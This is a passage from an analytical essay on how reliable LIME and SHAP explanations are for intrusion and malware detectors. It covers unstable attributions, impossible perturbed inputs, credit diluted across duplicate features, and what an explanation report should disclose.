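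On network intrusion data that extends UNSW-NB15, Shreekumar and colleagues found an overlap of 0.419 for LIME and 0.532 for SHAP. El-Mahmoud and colleagues found 1.00 for both, using a version of SHAP with no randomness between runs. The studies used different features, models and settings, so a stability score from one study is a poor guide to the same method elsewhere.

El-Mahmoud and colleagues also tested whether features with larger attributions had more effect on the detector's score. With the repaired copies, the correlation changed sign in five of twelve cases, four times from positive to negative. The repaired version may have given worse explanations, or the test may have been misleading. It replaces features with their averages, which can itself break the rules, so an explanation that was right about real traffic could have scored badly. They didn't measure how often either the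 explanations or the tests used invalid inputs.

Repairing an impossible input can also change what SHAP measures. Suppose SHAP keeps a flow's maximum packet size of 100 bytes and fills in a mean packet size of 500 bytes from the background data. A mean cannot exceed the maximum, so the repair must change one of them. If it changes the maximum, the calculation no longer measures the effect of keeping that feature. Even a valid input may be very unlike real traffic, because the rules exclude only impossible combinations.

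### Credit for features that the detector ignores

Conditional SHAP avoids impossible combinations of feature values, but it can assign importance to features that the detector doesn't use, as in the earlier example of packet count and size class. Mohseni and colleagues examine the consequences for malware detection, where many features describe the same property of a file.

Suppose a detector uses only one measure of packing, and the dataset contains m features, including that measure, that each reveal its value exactly. Shapley values average each feature's contribution over every order in which the features can be revealed. In each order, the first of the m features gets all the credit because the rest add no information. Each comes first in 1/m of the orders, so each receives 1/m of the total. If packing raises a file's score by 0.6 above average, the feature that the detector uses gets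 0.6 when it is alone and 0.2 when it has two equivalents. With eleven equivalents it gets 0.05, and the analyst could conclude that packing hardly matters.

Whether an unused feature gets positive or negative credit can also depend on the dataset. Suppose a detector outputs 1 for packed files and 0 for others, ignoring the only other feature, which is whether a file has a digital signature. Half of all files are packed. For a signed file, the signature gets half the difference between the average output for signed files and the average for all files. If 20% of signed files in the dataset are packed, its credit is (0.2 − 0.5)/2 = −0.15, so the signature seems to make the file safer. If 80% are packed, perhaps because criminals had stolen certificates, the credit is +0.15.

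To test the dilution, Mohseni and colleagues added exact copies of features to EMBER-2018 and measured how much credit the originals lost. With one copy of each of 20 features, the total credit of the originals fell by 49.5% for LightGBM, a classifier built from many decision trees, close to the 50% their formula predicts. With more copies, the loss stayed between 40% and 50%, although the formula predicts a loss approaching 100%. For XGBoost, a similar classifier, the average loss was 37.9%, but it varied greatly between groups of features.

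Mohseni and colleagues say that they held the detectors fixed, so only the explanations changed. But they attribute the levelling off to the fact that few of the trees' splits use the extra copies, which suggests that they retrained the detectors with the copies included. A retrained detector may actually use a copy instead of the original, even if its accuracy stays the same. The experiment is therefore better evidence that duplicate features make attributions hard to interpret than that SHAP misdescribes a fixed detector.

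The dilution theorem also doesn't apply to interventional SHAP, which gives no credit to a feature that the detector ignores. Mohseni and colleagues conclude that SHAP can be a limited diagnostic if the analyst states the data distribution and checks the result against knowledge of the field. That conclusion seems right. Their argument is stronger against treating attributions as a description of what the malware does than against using interventional attributions to study which inputs affect the detector.

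### Do imperfect explanations still help analysts?

Analysts have to process alerts with or without good explanations, so even an unreliable explanation could save time by suggesting where to look. Some evidence supports this. Warnecke and colleagues used explanations to find features unrelated to security that strongly affected predictions in all four of their systems. The VPN tree was similarly useful, although it was wrong about which bytes the network needed. In both cases, researchers treated the explanation as a lead and then examined the data.

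The benefit of explanations is harder to defend when analysts rely on them instead of examining the alerts. Suppose 50 of 1,000 alerts are real attacks, and the explanations look harmless for 90% of the false alarms and 10% of the attacks. An analyst who dismisses every alert with a harmless-looking explanation avoids examining 855 false alarms but misses five attacks. An analyst who uses the explanations only to decide which alerts to examine first will still find those five attacks if there is time to examine every alert.

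There is little direct evidence on whether explanations improve analysts' decisions. El-Mahmoud and colleagues cite studies in which practitioners said that explanations must help them verify and investigate alerts, but acknowledge that measuring any benefit to analysts would require human evaluation. The cited statements show what practitioners want, not whether explanations help them. A convincing experiment would use alerts with known outcomes and compare analysts who receive real explanations, no explanations, or plausible lists of randomly chosen features. If the random lists raised analysts' confidence as much as the real explanations did, confidence would be a poor measure of usefulness.

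Agreement between two methods doesn't provide much reassurance either. El-Mahmoud and colleagues found a slightly negative correlation (−0.137) between LIME's and SHAP's rankings for the same neural network on NSL-KDD. The researchers' versions of integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares a network's internal activations at two inputs, had correlations with each other above 0.91 on three datasets. But these two methods used the same network and chose their reference inputs by the same rule, so they could easily share an error.

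Analysts also need to consider who supplied the explanation, because a model's owner can deliberately make explanations of this kind misleading.

### What an explanation should disclose

An explanation should come with a description of its query set. For LIME, this includes how the program altered the input, how many copies it made and how it weighted them. For security data, it should also include the share of copies that broke a protocol or file-format rule, which a program can calculate by checking each copy before running the detector on it. If the share is high, much of the evidence comes from traffic or files that can't exist, though the explanation may still be correct.

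A SHAP explanation should be labeled with its background data and whether its values are interventional or conditional. The same feature could have a positive value when the alert is compared with 100 benign flows from this network last week and a negative value when it is compared with 100 flows from the training set. Explanations from methods such as integrated gradients should likewise be labeled with their reference input.

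The explanation should also include a measure of how much it varies when the program draws new samples and background data. If the same feature ranks first in each of 20 independent runs, the formula behind the 3/n rule gives a 95% upper limit of 14% on how often another feature would rank first. At the speeds Shreekumar and colleagues measured on network flows, 20 runs would take about 1.5 seconds with SHAP and 36 seconds with xNIDS. That is practical for an alert that a person will investigate, but not for every alert on a busy network.

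Finally, the explanation should include the result of a test on altered real inputs. For example, if the gaps between packets have the highest score in the explanation, the analyst can resend the traffic with shorter gaps, extract the features from the new recording and run the detector on them. The record stays valid because the metering software recalculates every feature that depends on the gaps. The report should also list those features, since any of them could have caused a change in the detector's score, as in the Heartbleed test. If the detector's score falls, the analyst has evidence that it depends on something the new recording changed. If it stays the same, the original gaps weren't necessary for this alert, and a blocking rule based on them could miss the next attack.
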